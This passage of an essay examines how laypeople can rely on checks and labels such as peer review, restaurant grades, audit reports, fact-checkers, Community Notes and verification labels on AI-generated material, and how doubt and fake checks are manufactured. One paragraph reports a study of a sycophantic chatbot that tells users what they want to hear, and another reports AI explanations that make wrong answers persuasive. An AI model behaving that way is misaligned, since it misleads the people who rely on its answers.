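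Some journals now publish records of their peer review. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* distinguishes transparent peer review, in which the journal publishes the reviewers' reports, its decisions and the authors' replies, from open peer review, which also names the reviewers. A layperson can't judge the reports, but she can see that somebody wrote them and whether the authors answered the objections. Journals usually publish reports only for papers they accept, though, so she can't tell from the reports how many papers are rejected.

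The Center for Open Science offers journals badges for open data, open materials and preregistration, which means the researchers filed their plan before they began. Jamieson and colleagues say editors saw authors comply more with journal policies after the journals adopted badges, although other causes may have contributed. The open data and open materials badges show only that a study can be checked, but a layperson could easily think it has been. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, avoids this confusion by giving one badge to papers whose materials are available and another to papers whose main results a different team has reproduced.

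Restaurant hygiene grades are easy for the public to see. In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing cards with a letter grade, based on an inspector's score, for restaurants to put in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, that restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to their hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) cast doubt on the fall in admissions. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced the cards, and they found the same apparent fall in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The evidence that diners used the grades is therefore stronger than the evidence that the grades reduced illness.

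Grades can also lose their meaning when inspectors grade too generously. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho reported that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. A visitor there learns almost nothing from an A, though a B is probably a reason to avoid a restaurant.

### How people respond to labels

An informative label helps only if people respond to what it means. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* with links to sources, which readers may take as a sign that an AI answer has support. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer.

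On a ten-point scale, answers with no citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Ding and colleagues concluded that citations raise trust even when they are random. But their estimates suggest that random citations raise it by only about 0.13 points, since relevant citations added 0.39 and randomness took away 0.27. They also analysed ten ratings from one person as though they came from ten people, which makes chance differences between the groups look more reliable than they are. The study is better evidence that readers value having citations than that they do not care what the citations contain.

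Participants moved the mouse over a citation, which showed its web address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one. Those who did this trusted the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts. Participants who came across a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions, so even a visible sign that the label was meaningless had little effect.

A favourable label may add little because people already assume the evidence is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, ran three experiments on public health information with 6,489 people in total. A note that the evidence was of high quality had about the same effect as no note. A note that its quality was low or uncertain reduced both people's trust in the information and their use of it. Akerlof's buyers offer less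 for every car they can't inspect, but these participants seem to have treated unlabelled evidence as good. If so, the word "unassessed", which the committee put on the rest of OpenAI's Yang–Mills material, may affect readers' trust more than a favourable label would.

But people may say they trust something less and still act on it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Labels disclosing this lowered trust slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. A label disclosing only that the system was an AI made no detectable difference.

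*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a study from King's College London, describes a label backed by real checking. In a first-year economics course, a lecturer used an AI tool to make podcasts, question sheets and study guides for half of the syllabus. A teaching assistant compared all of this material with the course documents and had the tool redo anything vague or wrong, which took her about half an hour a week. Students then received the material with the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

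A research assistant later talked to 36 of the students. Several had expected mistakes and relaxed when they saw the label, mainly because they knew the person who had done the checking. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," meaning the teaching assistant. Another said the label made him more critical, because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions. These accounts suggest that naming the checker builds more trust than the word "verified" alone. They can't show that the students' trust depended on the material's quality, since nobody saw the same label on bad material.

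The examination marks don't settle this either. Students did 2.34 marks out of 50 better in the half with the new materials, relative to the other half, than they had the previous year. But most of that difference came from a fall in marks in the other half, and the design can't separate the effect of the checking from the effect of extra study material.

### Guessing which findings are sound

Laypeople might not need a label if they could recognise weak research themselves. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology about 27 well-known findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Participants read a short plain-language description of each finding and guessed whether it had held up. Those given only the description were right 59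 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those also told how strong the original evidence was, in a number and a phrase such as "moderate evidence".

Since 14 of the 27 findings had replicated, someone who always guessed "yes" would have scored 52 per cent. The group did better when it largely agreed. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the team's own summary, nine of the ten findings that people believed most had replicated, while none of the four they doubted most had. Some of the raters knew how strong the evidence was.

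The result depends on an expert having prepared the descriptions. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, gave 405 online workers the abstracts and methods of 89 psychology papers from the project that had repeated 100 studies. The workers took the task seriously, and 92 per cent of their answers gave the right number of participants in the study. But on average they thought a paper had a 69 per cent chance of replicating, when 40 per cent had replicated, and they could not tell the papers that replicated from those that didn't. They were also more confident about papers they found easy to understand, which replicated less often. When a worker reported understanding an abstract clearly, the average prediction was 74 per cent and the actual rate was 32 per cent.

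The two studies used different findings, and Wang's were harder to judge, since researchers who predicted the same project's results in a survey were right only 58 per cent of the time. Even so, the comparison favours labels that describe the strength of the evidence in words a layperson can use. Readers who have only the paper may take clear writing as a sign of sound research. They also overestimated its quality, whereas the lemons argument predicts that they would mark it down.

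### Labels that outlast the checking

Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become cursory. A tutor who has to approve ten times as much material in the same hours will read it less closely, and an update to the AI model may introduce mistakes she isn't used to looking for. If she once missed 35 per cent of false claims and now misses 70, then by the table above, the confidence the label justifies has fallen from 73 per cent to 58, but students see the same label. Buyers of mortgage securities in 2006 were in a similar position, because the AAA rating on a new bond looked the same as the rating on older, safer ones.

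A paper can also keep its "peer reviewed" label after someone finds an error in it. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 papers that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Journals had corrected only 21.5 per cent of them. Some of the reports were probably mistaken or trivial, but when a real error goes uncorrected, a layperson who looks up the paper will still find it listed as peer reviewed, usually with no sign that anyone has objected.

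Jamieson and colleagues want journals to link each paper to later corrections and replications, and to make sure search services show them. They also want more precise terms, because journals use "retraction" both when authors withdraw a paper over an honest mistake and when an investigation finds misconduct, which may discourage honest authors from coming forward. Dang and Nguyen suggest that course teams log how long each check took and what it changed, so that they can notice a decline in checking before students rely on it.

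A simpler safeguard for the dam would be for the engineer's certificate to expire after two years, or as soon as the company raised the water level. The shopkeeper can't tell whether an old calculation still applies to the dam, but if the company stopped paying for checks, she could see from the date that the certificate had expired.

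## Fake checks and manufactured doubt

An out-of-date certificate at least records a real check, but some certificates record checks that never took place. The shopkeeper can also be misled into doubting a real check. Even after an engineer has properly checked the dam file and found it sound, somebody who would gain from doubt can make the question look unsettled.

### Journals that sell review

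In 2013 John Bohannon, a journalist writing for *Science*, invented a study in which a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. He gave it flaws that any competent reviewer should have seen and sent versions of it to 304 journals that charge authors a fee. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) reports that 157 accepted it and 98 rejected it. Another 20 were still considering it, and 29 seemed to be defunct. According to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), only 36 journals sent comments identifying the flaws, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

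The biologist Brembs objected that Bohannon had not tested journals that charge readers instead of authors, so the result can't show that one kind is worse than the other. It also doesn't give a rate for journals in general, because Bohannon took 137 of his targets from the librarian Jeffrey Beall's list of suspected sham publishers. But it does show that more than a hundred journals that claimed to review papers would print nonsense for a fee.

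A layperson could have noticed that some of the journals had abandoned their websites. She could also have looked a journal up on Beall's list or in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a register of supposedly sound journals. Bohannon reported that 82 per cent of the publishers on Beall's list that reached a decision accepted the paper, so the list was a useful warning. The directory was less help, since the figure for its publishers was 45 per cent. It later made its journals reapply under stricter rules.

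Paper mills, businesses that write bogus papers and sell places on the author list, submit to real journals, sometimes with the help of a corrupt editor. Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in 2025, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every year and a half, while the total number of scientific articles doubled every fifteen years. They also found that 45 editors at PLOS ONE, which had rejected Bohannon's paper, had handled about 1 per cent of all its articles but about 30 per cent of its later-retracted articles.

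A layperson has little chance of spotting these papers, because the journal is real and the review may have been too. Some mills used to give themselves away by running stolen text through software that swapped words for synonyms, which turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". A mill that uses a modern chatbot can avoid this mistake.

### Sites that pose as fact-checkers

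In April 2025 Russia launched the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN). Its abbreviation differs by one letter from that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certifies fact-checking organisations for their transparency and editorial independence. DW's *Fact check* (2025) names the founders as the state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, an organisation the European Union sanctioned in 2023 for spreading disinformation and running an earlier site called War on Fakes. Res Publica reports that Timofey Vasiliev helped to run both War on Fakes and the GFCN.

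The new site had a code of conduct, a list of experts and lessons on how to recognise fake news. One of its articles, on the Romanian elections, cited a European opinion survey for its claim that only 22 per cent of Romanians supported aid to refugees, but DW looked up the survey and found much higher support. A reader who checked a few claims might still have found no errors, since Res Publica notes that the site's content is often superficial and subtly slanted rather than false.

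Other signs were easier to see. *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders read 39 of the site's articles and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members. Another article called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol legal, and a note at the end described this as the author's personal position. The site's own code bars fact-checkers from expressing personal opinions. A reader could notice the contradiction without knowing property law, but she would have to read to the bottom of the page and then find the code.

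She could also have found out who was behind the site, because TASS's *Russia-led fact-checking association launches platform to fight fake news* reports that TASS established the association. Or she could have looked for the GFCN among the IFCN's members. McManagan, in *The 'fact check' network waging a war on truth*, counts 179 members, all organisations. Rosauro compared the rules and found that the GFCN also admits private individuals.

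### Certificates for audits that nobody did

The American audit firm BF Borgers had real credentials, unlike impostor sites, which copy someone else's. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In more than 500 of these, the firm's report falsely stated that its audit met the required standards.

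According to the SEC, in many audits staff at the firm BF Borgers copied the working papers from the client's previous audit, changed the dates, and passed them off as new. The papers described planning meetings that never happened and approvals that nobody gave. EY had at least collected documents about Wirecard's bank balances, though from the wrong people. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to pay 14 million dollars and to stop auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings.

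An investor who read one of the audit reports could not have known this. She might have learned more from the audit regulator's inspections. Daily Maverick (2024) reports that the latest review of the firm's work found deficiencies in every audit examined, more than twice the usual rate. She could also have counted the firm's filings, about fifty a month. But she would have had to suspect the auditor first, and people who read audit reports at all mostly want to know about the company.

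Copying is easier to see when somebody compares many certificates. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the software company Delve of faking evidence for the security reports that its clients show to their customers, and said the reports were nearly identical (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc. reports that Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The accusations remain unproven, but a customer with a single report could not have noticed a similarity. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to be curious if hundreds of companies all report no incidents.

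### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An explanation can also make an unchecked claim look checked, particularly if it includes citations and statistics. Fan, Zhang and Yuan tested this in *When AI Persuades* (2026) with 205 people, some from an American university and the rest from an online work platform. Each saw 40 exam-style questions, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and thirty were wrong. An AI model wrote the explanations for right and wrong answers in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

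Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65 per cent of cases, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). When they relied on what they already knew, their trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Prior knowledge went with more trust in right answers but hardly any less trust in wrong ones. This comparison may still overstate the benefit of prior knowledge, because participants gave their reasons after seeing each answer, and someone who recognised a right answer would naturally credit what she knew.

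Across all the ratings, right answers scored 0.37 points higher than wrong ones, so participants could partly tell them apart. They did best on easy questions, where wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, and the same happened in medicine and business. The most convincing explanations had a neutral tone and cited studies or statistics, as an expert's might.

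Fan and colleagues tested no doctors, lawyers or other trained professionals, so the study compares novices and experts only indirectly, through education. On a seven-point scale, people who had not finished a degree trusted wrong answers 0.19 points less than right ones. The gap was 0.56 for people with a bachelor's degree and 0.51 for the few with doctorates or professional degrees. More educated people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a gap of about half a point is not much protection against wrong answers.

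The participants could have grown suspicious of a citation and looked it up. Fan and colleagues propose software that would do this for readers, marking each figure and reference as verified or unverifiable, though they haven't tested it. It would catch invented references but not real ones that don't support the answer.

### The tobacco companies' strategy

Cigarette makers faced the reverse problem in the early 1950s, when researchers had real evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies' internal documents, made public largely through lawsuits in the 1990s, show that some of their own scientists took this evidence seriously. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link.

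In January 1954 the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. It told readers that the authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer and that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes. The companies also promised to pay for research, and set up a committee to do so. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson described the approach in a memo: "Doubt is our product". He thought doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind.

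Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced the strategy in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). The companies could create doubt without proving that smoking was safe. They paid for research on other causes of disease, which was often good science, and it gave them eminent experts who could truthfully testify that many things cause cancer. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a $45 million research programme for R. J. Reynolds. Oreskes and Conway show that Seitz and a few other physicists later helped to cast doubt on the science of acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

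The documents are strong evidence of what the companies intended. It is harder to say how many people kept smoking because of the campaign, since nicotine is addictive and advertising was widespread. But the campaign was well aimed, because laypeople who can't judge the studies will sensibly look at whether the experts agree.

### How genuine studies can mislead

A campaign of this kind can work even if nobody lies about a result or pays for a study. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) showed this with a computer model of scientists, policymakers and one propagandist. The scientists are trying to find out whether a new option, B, is better or worse than a familiar one, A. They test B, share their results honestly, and revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. The policymakers do no research and learn from the results they receive. In each round,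 the propagandist shows the policymakers only the scientists' results that favour A.

An example with invented figures shows why this works. Suppose an old drug helps 50 per cent of patients. A new drug helps either 55 or 45 per cent, and a policymaker starts with even odds on those two possibilities. Each patient the new drug helps multiplies her odds that it is the better drug by 55/45, and each patient it fails multiplies them by 45/55.

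Suppose a new drug is better than the old one, and twenty teams each test it on ten patients. By chance, about a quarter of these small studies will find that it helped fewer than half of the patients. The maker of the old drug then sends a policymaker only those five studies.

| What the policymaker sees | Patients helped | Her probability that the new drug is better |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies | 110 of 200 | 98% |
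| The five studies the company sends | 17 of 50 | 4% |
| Those five and two typical others | 28 of 70 | 6% |

Every study in the table is genuine. Over a wide range of settings in the full model, the policymakers' beliefs were highly accurate without a propagandist and about as wrong as they could be with one.

The policymakers' one mistake in the model is to treat the results they receive as a fair sample. A real policymaker might ask why a drug company is sending her studies. If she learned that twenty teams had tried the drug and the company had found only five unfavourable results, she should be about 94 per cent confident from that count alone that the new drug is better, because a worse drug would have produced about ten. Larger studies would help too. With 100 patients in each, only about 13 per cent would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would,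 so the company would have almost nothing to send.

### Why doubt is easier to fake

A fake check has to imitate a real one, so a suspicious reader can compare the two. The GFCN's founders, for example, needed a name, a code and a list of experts that resembled those of real fact-checkers. Real fact-checkers can also disown an imitation, as the IFCN's director did when she told DW that her organisation doesn't regard the GFCN as part of professional fact-checking.

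Someone who manufactures doubt only needs to make experts appear to disagree. A few qualified experts nearly always dissent, and a few studies nearly always reach the wrong result by chance. No institution can declare a disagreement fake, because honest disagreement looks the same. Manufacturing doubt also requires less of the audience than faking a check does. A false certificate is useless to the dam company unless residents believe the dam is safe, while someone who wants to delay repairs after an engineer has found a fault succeeds if residents merely postpone a decision. Hardwig's advice to suspend belief when experts disagree would help people who manufacture doubt.

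Fake checks can serve the same purpose. MediaConnect's *What solutions are there to the hijacking of fact-checking?* quotes Jeanne Cavelier of Reporters Without Borders, who thinks the Russian network aims more to confuse people about what is true than to convince them. A reader who finds two fact-checkers contradicting each other may stop trusting both.

The difference is one of degree, though. BF Borgers was a licensed firm, so it could sign false reports without imitating anyone. Doubt can also become expensive to maintain. The cigarette companies had to pay for it for decades while the evidence against them grew.

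### Registers, signatures and disclosed funding

A public register of accredited checkers is the most direct defence against impostors. A layperson can look up a fact-checker in the IFCN's list in a minute without judging any of the fact-checker's articles. But she has to know which register to trust, and anyone can start a rival one, which is roughly what the GFCN did. Registration also doesn't show that a particular check was done properly. BF Borgers's clients would have found their auditor registered until the SEC acted.

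A signed verdict names the person responsible or carries a digital signature that others can't forge. It would protect the shopkeeper from a forged letter in which an engineer seems to withdraw her warning, and it makes a false report easier to punish. But a signature doesn't prove that the engineer did any work, since Benjamin Borgers's signature on a false report would have been genuine.

Disclosing funding helps against a campaign that pays for research, since a smoker who knew that tobacco money supported an expert could discount his testimony. It is less useful against selective sharing, because the scientists who did the studies may have taken no money from the company and could truthfully declare no conflict of interest. In that case, laypeople need to know who chose the studies and sent them. Strict rules can also work against an honest dissenter, who may have to take industry money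 if nobody else will pay for the work.

The best defence against selective sharing is a list of every study that researchers have begun, such as the registers in which medical researchers record trials before they enrol patients. With such a list, the policymaker can see that the five studies she saw came from a total of twenty. The list works only if researchers register all their studies and report the results, and somebody has to count the studies for people who would never look at the list. The shopkeeper has no such list for her dam, but if the company sends her three favourable reports from engineers, she can ask how many it commissioned.

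## Partisan distrust of fact-checkers and scientific bodies

The tobacco companies tried to persuade smokers that the experts disagreed. A politician can do similar damage by persuading his supporters that the experts belong to the other party. This threatens the sixth premise, that the layperson has no good reason to discount a checker's report.

Researchers can test by experiment whether distrust stops people from believing a verdict. Whether their disbelief is reasonable is a separate question, which depends on what the checker is like. A Republican who ignores a fact-checker and a Democrat who ignores a health agency may both be right to do so, or both be wrong.

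### Trust by party

In early 2019 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether fact-checking by news outlets and other organisations tends to deal fairly with all sides or to favour one. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor*, reported that 70 per cent of Republicans and 29 per cent of Democrats thought it tended to favour one side. These figures are old, and they don't show whether respondents had read any fact-checks.

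Republicans think better of scientists than of fact-checkers. In a survey reported in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,111 adults how much confidence they had in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". It found that 77 per cent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. The Republican share fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly moved since. The question is about motives, so someone could think that scientists mean well and still doubt their findings.

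Views of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, depend more on who is president. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that the share of Democrats who trusted it for reliable vaccine information fell from 88 per cent in September 2023 to 55 per cent in January 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that Democrats' ratings of most federal agencies fell while Republicans' rose, and notes similar shifts after earlier changes of president. But the CDC's gains among Republicans did not make up for its losses. In September 2026, only 26 per cent of Americans thought it was doing an excellent or good job, a record low (Adkins, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, 2026).

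Recent polls differ on which party trusts the CDC more. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026) found trust 33 points higher among Republicans, while Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (2026) and KFF found it higher among Democrats. Gallup's 2025 figures, reported in Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025), put the parties almost level.

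| What people said | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides | early 2019 | 69% | 28% | Walker and Gottfried |
| Confident that scientists act in the public's interest | published January 2026 | 90% | 65% | Pew Research Center |
| Trust university scientists' health recommendations | spring 2026 | 87% | 69% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health |
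| Trust the CDC's health recommendations | spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health |
| Trust the CDC for reliable health information | mid-2026 | 58% | 49% | KFF |
| Have a favourable view of the CDC | autumn 2026 | 54% | 41% | Pew Research Center |
| Think the CDC does an excellent or good job | September 2025 | 34% | 29% | Axios |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the conflict between the Harvard and KFF polls. Harvard's interviewers first told people that the agencies had new leaders under Trump and asked whether this had changed their trust. They then asked about the CDC's recommendations, whereas KFF asked about reliable information. A Democrat may believe the CDC's figures on flu but reject its new advice on vaccines, so his answer will depend on which of these the question brings to mind. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll*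 (2026) reports that Democrats' trust fell from 92 to 34 per cent in a year. Some of that fall may come from the reminder about new leaders, if the earlier poll didn't include one.

### Whether distrust stops people from believing a verdict

In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw no labels, while others saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts. On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6 per cent and willingness to share them by 24.7 per cent. Among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent.

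These are relative reductions. If 40 per cent of people would believe a headline without a label, a label would lower that to about 29 per cent on average, and to about 35 per cent among the distrustful. Distrust therefore halved the effect on belief but didn't remove it. People may tell a pollster that fact-checkers favour one side and still treat a warning as some reason for caution, especially about a headline they don't much care about.

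The experiments measured reactions to single headlines within one session, and participants couldn't avoid the labels as they could on their own phones. A person who has followed a politician for ten years may react differently to a warning on one of that politician's speeches.

The labels also gave little explanation. For *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking* (2024), Chiara Drolsbach, Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts. Some saw a bare warning on the misleading posts, and others saw a short text explaining what was wrong. People in both parties found the texts more trustworthy than the warnings. The explanation seemed to be the main reason, since people did not trust a bare warning from ordinary users as much.

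In 2025 Martel, Rand and three colleagues asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether a post is harmfully misleading. Republicans rated expert panels lower than Democrats did, but still higher than a basic panel of laypeople. Both parties gave higher ratings to larger lay panels whose members knew about the news and discussed each post. Much of the distrust thus seems to be a matter of degree, and the way a checker works can reduce it.

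### When distrust is a good reason

Like any label, a fact-checker's verdict is worthless as evidence only if she would give it whether the statement was true or false. If she is somewhat biased, her verdict is still some evidence.

Critics often complain about which statements fact-checkers choose. *PolitiFact Angrily Obsesses Over Trump on 'Fact Checks,' Goes Soft on Biden* (2020), from the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, counts 297 statements by Trump that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated in 2017 and 2018, about 70 per cent of them as mostly false or worse. These figures don't establish bias, because a president attracts more checks than other politicians, and Trump may have made more false statements.

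Suppose, though, that the selection really is slanted. Two parties each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. A fact-checker flags 100 of one party's false claims and 20 of the other's, and never makes a mistake. A reader who counts the verdicts will wrongly conclude that one party makes false claims five times as often as the other. She would also be wrong to reject any single verdict, since all 120 are correct. The slant does affect how much she can trust an unflagged claim. If it comes from the party with 100 flagged claims, it has an 89 per cent chance of being true (800 of 900). If it comes from the other party, the chance is 82 per cent (800 of 980), barely above the 80 per cent she could have assumed before any checking.

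Slanted verdicts would be a better reason to disbelieve a fact-checker than a slanted choice of which claims to check. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared the verdicts of PolitiFact and another site, Snopes, on 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for small differences between the rating scales, they found one conflict. This is good evidence that the verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence against a bias that both sites share, because sites with the same bias would also tend to agree.

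Fact-checkers and health officials have also made mistakes that many people remember. In September 2020 PolitiFact gave its worst rating to a virologist's claim that the Covid-19 virus came from a laboratory, then withdrew the rating in May 2021 because the question had become more widely disputed among scientists. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, saying they were not effective in preventing the public from catching the virus. About a month later, the CDC recommended that people cover their faces. Such cases can reasonably make a layperson more cautious, especially about confident verdicts on new questions, but they give her less reason to doubt a verdict on an old question supported by a large body of evidence.

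Political control of an agency can do more harm than an honest mistake, because the agency's conclusions may then no longer depend on the evidence. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. The CDC's director, Susan Monarez, lost her job that August and told the Senate that Kennedy had wanted her to promise in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations. Kennedy disputed her account. Changes the CDC made in October 2025 and January 2026 reduced the number of diseases for which it recommends routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11.

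If Monarez's account is right, a parent can learn very little from a CDC recommendation on this subject, since the agency might have made it whatever the studies showed. Many people in both parties have doubts of this kind. In KFF's January poll, only 44 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans had at least some confidence that federal health agencies base decisions on science rather than on officials' personal views.

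People also distinguish between an agency's staff and its leaders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reports an Annenberg survey in which 67 per cent had confidence in career scientists at the health agencies and 43 per cent in the agencies' leaders. We would expect this gap if distrust follows political control. But ratings of nearly every agency Gallup asked about fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans, and some of that change probably reflects party loyalty instead of a judgement about each agency's work.

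### Distrust taught in advance

Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside experts. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear from those experts. In an echo chamber, members do hear from them, but their leaders have already taught them that outsiders are dishonest or malicious. Exposure to other views can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the leaders have predicted the criticism and each new example seems to prove them right.

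A dam company's manager could tell his supporters in January that outside engineers will call the dam unsafe in the spring because they want the repair contract. When an engineer does call it unsafe, the supporters would trust the manager more than before.

They have drawn the wrong conclusion, because a manager who knew of a fault could make the same prediction, and it would be more likely to come true. In the earlier example with groundless alarms, residents heard an alarm below 79 per cent of unsafe dams and 50 per cent of safe ones, so an alarm is still evidence of a fault even if the manager predicted it. The engineer's report stops being evidence only for someone who already believes that outside engineers would object to any dam.

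Nguyen thinks that a person who grew up in an echo chamber may reason carefully from what she has learned and be largely blameless for her beliefs. Some members would be warranted in disbelieving outsiders if warrant requires only good reasoning from the evidence a person has, but not if it requires a reliable process, because they would reject an outsider's correct verdict as readily as a wrong one.

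A layperson can often tell justified distrust from the distrust found in an echo chamber. Someone with a good reason to doubt a checker can usually point to something the checker did and name another checker she would trust. Members of an echo chamber discount everyone outside it, whatever those people report. Most Americans don't seem to be in an echo chamber about health. In KFF's mid-2026 poll, 86 per cent trusted their own doctor, including large majorities in both parties.

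### Meta's change and Community Notes

From December 2016 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts in the United States. When they rated a post false, Meta put a label on it, showed it to fewer people, and used software to find matching copies. In January 2025 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. The American programme ended that April. Meta replaced it with notes that users write and rate, which don't reduce a post's reach.

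In September 2025 Meta said that more than 70,000 people had written about 15,000 notes, of which it had published 6 per cent. That is about 900 notes in five months across platforms with well over a hundred million American users. The effect on false posts is hard to isolate, partly because Meta relaxed its rules on other kinds of content at the same time.

Meta copied the idea from X, formerly Twitter, and started with X's published software. On X, any user who joins the Community Notes programme can propose a note on a post, and other members rate how helpful it is. X doesn't simply count votes. Its software assumes that the rating a person gives a note is roughly

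rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

where a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. Here μ is the average rating across all notes, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this person usually is. The viewpoints *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ belong to the person and the note, and their product is large when the two match. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the part of a note's support that viewpoint doesn't explain. X publishes a note when *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4 and it has enough ratings. Nobody has to state a party, because the software works out viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in the past.

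Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Everyone on the first side finds a note helpful and nobody on the second side does. The numbers fit if *f*ₙ is 0.5 and *i*ₙ is 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 is 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 is 0. The note stays hidden, even if the first side supplies 90 of its 100 ratings. If 90 per cent of one side and 80 per cent of the other find a note helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.55 and the note appears. (X's software also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a real note needs more support than this.)

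The published notes seem to be accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2024 that 97.5 per cent of a sample of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and Rand (2025) found that notes marked as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. People with opposed viewpoints had to agree on these notes, so the finding weakens the argument that fact-checkers must be biased because they criticise Republicans more often. It doesn't settle the question, because users still choose which posts to write notes about.

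Community notes often appear too late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a post gets about 46 per cent fewer reposts after a note appears on it, but only about 12 per cent fewer over its whole life, because much of the sharing happens before the note arrives. Coverage is also poor. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90 per cent of the notes users had proposed by early 2025 never appeared.

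### What cross-partisan agreement leaves out

People often discount a verdict because only the other side's supporters approved it, and a note published on X removes that reason. Readers needn't trust a particular organisation, and X publishes the ratings and the code, so outsiders can test whether it followed its own rule for publishing notes. Both sides can still share a mistake, so their agreement isn't proof. The notes also depend partly on the fact-checkers they were meant to replace. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that at least one note in twenty cited a professional fact-checker, and that the share was higher among notes that users rated helpful.

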